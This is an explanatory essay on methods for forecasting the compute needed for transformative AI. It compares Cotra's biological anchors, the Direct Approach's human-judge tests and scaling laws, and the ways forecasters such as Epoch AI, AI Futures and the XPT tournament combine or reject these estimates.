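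Comparing brains and computers on a single task can give almost any ratio of compute. By Shor's estimate, people use a few quadrillion times more compute than a desktop computer to add two numbers, but nobody concludes that a transformative model could be that much smaller than a brain. Another commenter suggested a much better test, which is to ask how much of a bee's whole behaviour researchers could reproduce by combining existing algorithms. If networks needed far more compute than a bee to do most of what it does, that would count against Cotra's assumption about speed. But the test would cover only the compute needed to run a model. Bees seem to need far fewer examples than networks do, so the compute needed for training could still be very different.

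### When would a training run refute an anchor?

If transformative AI arrived after a training run equivalent to 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, that would refute the evolution anchor as a best estimate but not as an upper bound. To refute the upper bound, developers would have to use more than 10^41 FLOP and still fail to build transformative AI.

A failed run counts against an anchor only if it resembles the training that the anchor describes. For example, using 10^38 FLOP to train a model to predict the next word would not test the long-horizon anchor. The evolution anchor assumes a search for good designs, and one enormous run with a fixed design would leave most of that search undone.

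Most failures will only shift the weights, because each anchor covers a range of values. For example, suppose the short-horizon anchor has a weight of 20%, and a run has an 80% chance of being enough if that anchor is right and a 10% chance otherwise. If the run fails, the anchor's weight falls to about 5%. A single run can rule out only a strict version, which treats one number as definitely enough. The claim that 10^24 FLOP is enough has already failed in this way.

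Even the arrival of transformative AI might not show which anchor was closest. Suppose it takes 10^29 physical FLOP in 2030. Converted to the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, that is close to the genome anchor if algorithms have improved threefold a year, but above the long-horizon anchor if they have improved tenfold a year. An anchor could also be close by accident. According to Astral Codex Ten, it is still hard to tell whether Cotra's weighted average landed near a plausible value because the method worked or because she was lucky.

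### Timing human judges

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would practise until experienced and earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. The experimenters would compare the volunteers with an ideal judge, then repeat the comparison with other models to see whether the slowdown stays constant.

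The ideal judge is the difficult part because, as Liu points out, nobody can calculate the exact probability that a person would write a given phrase, especially one that appears nowhere in the available text. The experimenters could use the excess loss from a scaling law instead, but Chinchilla's published and refitted constants give values that differ by a factor of 1.6, and so would the measured slowdown. Liu suggests asking people to distinguish two language models. The calculation would then be exact because both models' probabilities are known, but people may be better or worse at telling a model from a human than at telling two models apart.

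When Epoch AI last updated its interactive model, in March 2024, it said there was still no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognize text written by a model. Several studies come close to measuring this.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, asked people to judge whether text was machine-written, starting with 16 tokens and doubling the length up to a maximum of 192. Online workers did no better than chance. Students who had first gone through ten examples were right 71% of the time at the full length, and the best of them reached at least 85%. The text came from the language model GPT-2, and the team varied how each word was chosen from the model's probabilities. When the choice was limited to the 40 most likely words, the students' accuracy was lowest, at 64%, but an automatic detector's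 was highest, at 88%. The limit removes odd words, which people notice, but makes common words appear too often, which the detector can pick up. The gap between people and a better judge therefore depends on how the text differs from human writing, which counts against assuming a constant slowdown.

The slowdown also depends on who is judging. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which players read a passage sentence by sentence and guessed where a machine had taken over from a human writer. They found the exact sentence 23% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Players who had a detailed guide and earned course credit for their scores improved with practice, while others did not. Even when the passage switched to an unrelated news article, players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5.

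Experience with newer models helps people a great deal in recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five frequent users of language models to judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-written. The users' majority vote was wrong about only one. They read whole articles, so the result doesn't show how much text they needed.

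Conversations give less consistent results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish in which the judges' final answers were right 47% of the time and wrong 44%. These results did not support the researchers' advance prediction that judges would beat chance. But in timed group chats described in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people were right 72% of the time.

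None of these studies timed an ideal judge, but two of the results can give rough slowdowns. Liu used a 2023 online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time. If the other player is treated as GPT-4 and the excess loss is taken from DeepMind's formula, the slowdown is 5 to 14. The same method gives a slowdown of at least 80 for the students' results on GPT-2. In the worked example with refitted constants, the requirement is 3 × 10^36 FLOP for a slowdown of 10 and about 2 × 10^31 for a slowdown of 80. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so they don't cleanly refute a constant slowdown, but the existing data leave the requirement uncertain by at least five orders of magnitude.

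### The proposed test on games

Games can be used to test whether a system that is hard to distinguish from an expert is also as good as one. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested using their method to estimate the compute needed to master tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing the estimates with the compute that successful programs used.

For chess, researchers would train models of several sizes to predict human moves and fit a scaling law to their errors. If a model has to last 250 moves before a grandmaster can identify it, and the grandmaster's slowdown is 50, its excess loss must be at most

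1.76 × 50 / 250 = 0.35 nats per move.

The scaling law then gives the compute needed. An ideal judge could identify such a model after only five moves, so it might play noticeably worse than a grandmaster. If it did, the method would not have given a valid upper bound, at least with that slowdown.

Training a model to the calculated loss and seeing how well it plays would test the estimate better than comparing the estimate with past programs. If a Go program had used a millionth of the estimated compute, the bound would still be correct, only very loose. Many of the best programs also learned by playing against themselves instead of imitating people.

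The 2023 paper proposed this test without reporting a result. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support a link between loss and skill, but they don't test whether the method gives the right loss for a grandmaster.

### Forecasts registered in advance

One simple top-down threshold that a forecaster might have set for transformative AI, predicting text as well as people do, has already failed. A 2020 presentation put people's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words a predictor is choosing between, so lower is better) at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which suggested that models were still some way from the threshold. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) criticises this comparison for using different texts, and reports two small experiments in which models did better than people. Models had therefore passed the threshold by 2022,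 and no transformation followed.

Researchers can also test a scaling law by publishing a forecast before training a model. If well-run training repeatedly missed such forecasts by more than their stated error, the law would be unreliable for predicting larger runs. Marin's accurate forecast for a run 300 times larger than its experiments supports the law over that range, but it provides no evidence about what loss a transformative model would need to reach.

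*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's assumptions with a forecasting tournament's predictions about spending on the largest AI experiment and training efficiency on ImageNet. These predictions test assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow, but not about how much of it transformative AI needs.

Time-horizon forecasts can be proved wrong sooner, because their milestone comes before transformative AI. If a system reaches the chosen horizon and its developer still needs human programmers, the forecast used the wrong horizon. This test works only if forecasters register the horizon in advance and keep to it, since they could otherwise choose a longer one after each failure.

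| Method | Observation that would refute it | Possible before transformative AI? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain speed as a guide to model speed | Networks need far more or far less compute than small animals for most of the same behaviour | Yes | Bees used about 1,000 times more on one task; inconclusive |
| Lifetime, genome and neural network anchors, as estimates | Transformative AI arrives far below the anchor, or suitable training fails far above it | Only the failure above it | Strict lifetime version refuted; the rest open |
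| Evolution anchor, as an upper bound | A suitable search using more than 10^41 FLOP fails | Yes, but far beyond present compute | Untested |
| Scaling law | Large runs repeatedly miss registered forecasts of loss | Yes | Accurate over a 300-fold extension; untested near 10^32 FLOP |
| Direct Approach: constant slowdown | The slowdown changes greatly between models for the same judges | Yes | Indirect evidence against it; no direct measurement in the studies above |
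| Direct Approach: indistinguishable means competent | A model passes the test but performs worse than the experts it imitates | Yes, in games | Proposed in 2023 without a result |
| Time-horizon trend | A system reaches the registered horizon but can't replace a company's programmers | Yes | Horizon not yet reached |

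## How forecasters have weighed and combined the two

Few of these tests have given a clear result, so forecasters still have to decide how far to trust each kind of evidence. Suppose a forecaster has a top-down estimate of the compute requirement centred at 10^32 FLOP and a brain-based estimate centred at 10^36 FLOP. Each is a normal distribution in log FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The forecaster can combine them in two main ways.

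### Mixtures and products

A mixture suits a forecaster who thinks one hypothesis is right but doesn't know which. The forecaster gives each curve a weight, here one half, and averages the curves at every point. The result is centred midway between them, at 10^34 FLOP. Its variance is the variance within each curve plus the variance between their centres, 3² + 2² = 13, so its spread is about 3.6.

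Taking the product of the two curves suits a forecaster who thinks both estimates are noisy readings of the same quantity, like two thermometers in one room. The forecaster multiplies the curves at every point and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. For bell curves, the precisions (one divided by the variance) add. Here the sum is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, which gives a variance of 4.5 and a spread of about 2.1. The centre is again 10^34.

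| Way of combining the two curves | Centre (FLOP) | Spread (orders of magnitude) | Chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 10^34 | 3.6 | 14% |
| Product, independent errors | 10^34 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Product, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 10^34 | 2.6 | 6% |
| Cheaper of two independent routes | 4 × 10^31 | 2.7 | 27% |

Multiplying the two distributions assumes that their errors are independent. If the estimates share inputs, they also share some errors, and the second adds less information. When the errors have correlation r, the combined variance is 9(1 + r)/2, so two estimates with identical errors (r = 1) are no better than one. Cotra's anchors and the Direct Approach both rely on scaling experiments with language models, so multiplying their distributions gives too narrow a result.

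The product of the two curves also has the same spread however far apart their centres are. If the centres were 10^24 and 10^41, Cotra's unadjusted totals for a human lifetime and for evolution, the product would still have a spread of 2.1, around a value that both curves make unlikely. A disagreement this large is a good reason to suspect that at least one estimate isn't measuring the requirement.

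The last row of the table applies if the estimates describe two different ways to build the system, either of which would work. Developers need only the one that takes less compute, so the combined estimate is lower than both. Karnofsky's upper bound rests on this reasoning.

### Roodman's objection to averaging

Cotra's forecast is a weighted mixture of six anchors, with weights from 5% to 30%, plus 10% for the possibility that requirements are higher. In an April 2020 review of her draft, David Roodman argued that the anchors contradict one another even though all of them are, in principle, estimates of the same quantity. Averaging them, he argued, discards the information that they should agree. He wrote that in pure Bayesian reasoning one would multiply the distributions instead.

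Roodman wanted forecasters to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors instead of combining them mechanically. He suggested a single framework with two levels of training. The inner level is the training of one neural network, or one animal's learning as it grows up. The outer level is the search for a good design, by AI researchers or by evolution, and each step of that search uses a whole run of the inner level. The lifetime and evolution anchors are then compatible, because one describes a single inner run and the other describes the whole search. Forecasters would still have to estimate how many runs engineers need. If they needed a thousand runs of 10^30 FLOP each, for example, the total would be 10^33 FLOP.

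Some readers of the review replied that Cotra's anchors are competing hypotheses about the first transformative system. That system can't have both a short and a long effective horizon, so multiplying those two curves would be meaningless. They are right about the calculation, because rival hypotheses should be averaged as a mixture. Multiplying makes more sense within an anchor, for inputs such as the brain's speed, where Carlsmith's four methods all estimate one quantity. Roodman's framework is still an improvement, because it replaces a choice between widely different totals with a question about how engineers search.

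Neither rule fits the Direct Approach and Cotra's neural network anchors very well. The Direct Approach describes training a model to imitate human text, while Cotra's anchors allow for training on much longer tasks. If both routes would work, the "cheaper of two" calculation is closer to the truth. But the estimates also share the assumption that present training methods can succeed at all, and no way of combining them removes the risk that this assumption is wrong.

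### Do the extreme anchors cancel out?

Astral Codex Ten defended Cotra's average by arguing that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. This is true of the median, which depends on how much weight lies on each side of it and hardly at all on how far away that weight is. Moving the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP would leave the median of her distribution almost unchanged. If six equally wide curves were multiplied instead of averaged, the same change would move the centre of the result by two thirds of an order of magnitude.

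Critics reply that averaging helps when several sound methods differ because of noise, or when a sensible process produced the list of hypotheses, but that it can't fix a bad list. They give the example of a government's chief economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%. In the economist's low scenario, Christ returns and all paid work ends, and in the high scenario, alien technology causes a boom. The two scenarios may cancel out, but the government would have serious doubts about the rest of the forecast.

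Cancellation also stabilizes only the middle of the distribution. The probability of transformative AI within a few years comes almost entirely from the lowest anchors, so their weights matter greatly to anyone planning for an early arrival.

Another exchange concerned how much weight to give a weak argument when no better one exists. A defender of Cotra's method thought that people with only vague opinions should change their views a lot in response to the first argument with some connection to reality. A sceptic replied that adding an unlikely hypothesis to a mixture of hypotheses barely changes it. The defender then said he gave the framework a medium probability of being broadly sound, so they disagreed mainly about how much weight it deserved.

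### Epoch AI's weights in 2023

For a review of forecasting models, Epoch AI asked eight staff members how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate. It scaled each person's answers to add up to one, then averaged the eight answers for each model.

| Model | Average weight | Range of weights | Chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
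| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% |

None of the five models derives a compute requirement from scaling laws. The main alternative to Cotra's model was Davidson's semi-informative priors, which treat AI research as a long series of failed attempts and estimate the chance that the next one succeeds. The phase-transition model uses the history of shifts to faster economic growth, and the insights-based model counts major discoveries. The last model forecasts when computers could simulate a scanned human brain. Most staff preferred models based on the causes of AI progress to models based on historical frequencies, but some weighted the two kinds equally.

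The chance of transformative AI by 2050 is about 16% using the weights of the person who trusted Cotra's model least, and about 41% using the weights of the person who trusted it most.

Epoch combined the models as a mixture because each starts from different assumptions. It also took the geometric mean of the odds from five judgement-based forecasts, which came from surveys, forecasting groups and individuals. With this method, agreement between forecasters doesn't make the combined forecast more confident. Two forecasts of 70% combine to 70%, whereas treating them as independent evidence, starting from even odds, would give 84%. The lower figure is sensible when the forecasters have read the same research, because their views aren't independent.

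The models' combined median was 2089, and the judgement-based median was 2045. The models' median was later mostly because the historical models gave a substantial chance that AI would take centuries.

### Comparing brains with scaling laws

In 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* compared Cotra's anchors and the Direct Approach as two ways to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs, without giving either a numerical weight. It noted that most recent median forecasts fell 10 to 40 years ahead, but warned that forecasters may copy one another. It argued that the evidence was strong enough to justify preparing for an early arrival.

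A companion article described the two models' results as "not vastly dissimilar", although the Direct Approach's median was two decades earlier. When a reader questioned this, Convergence Analysis replied that the range of possible dates is vast, and that reasonable changes to the Direct Approach's inputs could move its median by decades. The reply is fair, but it makes the agreement less impressive, because two very wide forecasts will usually overlap. The dates also depend on assumptions about how fast compute will grow, so comparing them doesn't directly compare the estimates of how much compute transformative AI needs.

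Forecasters who have settled on a compute requirement can still disagree widely about dates. Barnett lowered the Direct Approach's bound to a central estimate of 10^32 FLOP, and at first gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. A commenter pointed out that Davidson's model, with aggressive settings and a median of 10^31 FLOP, gave 28%. Barnett attributed most of the gap to possible regulation or war, slow progress in robotics, and doubts about the model. The commenter replied that doubts about the model should raise a probability as low as 2%. Barnett agreed that something like 3% to 6% would have been better.

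### GATE keeps the brain

Epoch AI kept using biological estimates after publishing the Direct Approach. *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation affects the economy, sets the compute needed to automate all tasks at 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41. Both the figure and the range come from Cotra's report. To estimate the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks, the modellers raised Carlsmith's central figure for the brain about thirtyfold, because they considered the brain highly efficient.

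*GATE* calls the training requirement highly uncertain and lets users change it. The default is probably too high even on Cotra's assumptions. Cotra's estimates are for 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, and its explanation of the default doesn't adjust for the difference. If algorithms improved threefold a year, five years of progress would lower the requirement by a factor of 243, to about 10^34 FLOP. Even with the higher figure, *GATE*'s median date for artificial general intelligence is 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, because *GATE* projects that AI will speed up its own development.

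### Why AI Futures prefers benchmarks

The AI Futures forecasters consider benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain, but in December 2025 they said the brain-based method had a "surprisingly good track record". They were referring to old predictions by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, which seemed good compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said.

This only weakly supports Cotra's anchors. The three forecasters relied on the brain's processing speed and did not estimate how much compute training would take. Two of their predicted dates are still in the future, and Moravec's accuracy depends on which of his dates one counts. It is also easy to pick out successful forecasters afterwards and forget others who used similar methods.

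The AI Futures Project also adjusts its own model's results. In December 2025, Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown errors and data shortages. In August 2026, each forecaster gave separate weights to time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue. All three measure AI systems or their use, so evidence from the brain no longer had any direct weight in setting the requirement. The group found it "somewhat encouraging" that the three methods gave similar dates, although all three use the same projection of effective compute.

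The November update worked more like multiplying probability distributions, because keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate gave more weight to scenarios that had predicted the new evidence. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues reported that afterwards all the forecasters expected it in 2027. One strong observation changed the forecast more than most choices of weights would have, so any error in METR's estimate matters a great deal.

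### Forecasters who accept neither

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 forecasters. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, used the participants' predictions about spending and algorithms as inputs to the Direct Approach, then compared the results with the participants' own forecasts.

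| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2070, from the Direct Approach with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, their own view | 3.75% | 16% |
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070, their own view | 13% | 25% |
| Growth in world output above 15% in some year by 2100, their own view | 3% | 10% |

Hadshar concluded that the participants would very probably reject the model's assumptions. Their forecasts give a rough upper bound on how likely they could have thought the Direct Approach was to be right. If the superforecasters gave it probability w, their forecast should be at least 0.53w, so a forecast of 3.75% implies that w is at most about 7%. For the experts, the limit is about 25%.

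The superforecasters' scepticism may have more to do with economics than with compute. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that by 2100 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey defined transformative AI by growth in world output above 15%, which superforecasters thought very unlikely even by 2100. Someone can expect artificial general intelligence without expecting such growth if they think regulation, physical bottlenecks or slow adoption will limit it, and neither brain estimates nor scaling laws account for those limits.

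But the answers weren't entirely consistent. In the question about transformative AI, superforecasters gave a slightly higher chance of economic growth above 15% by 2070 than they gave by 2100 in another question. They also badly underestimated investment. Their forecasts implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's recent figure is 3.5-fold a year. This is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of compute, but it doesn't show whether their doubts about economic growth are right.

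Forecasters who reject both methods can have very different timelines. *Timelines to Transformative AI* reports that Hanson expected human-level AI to take more than a century, while Yudkowsky said in 2023 that general AI might take three years or fifteen, but he didn't really expect it to take fifty without a catastrophe.
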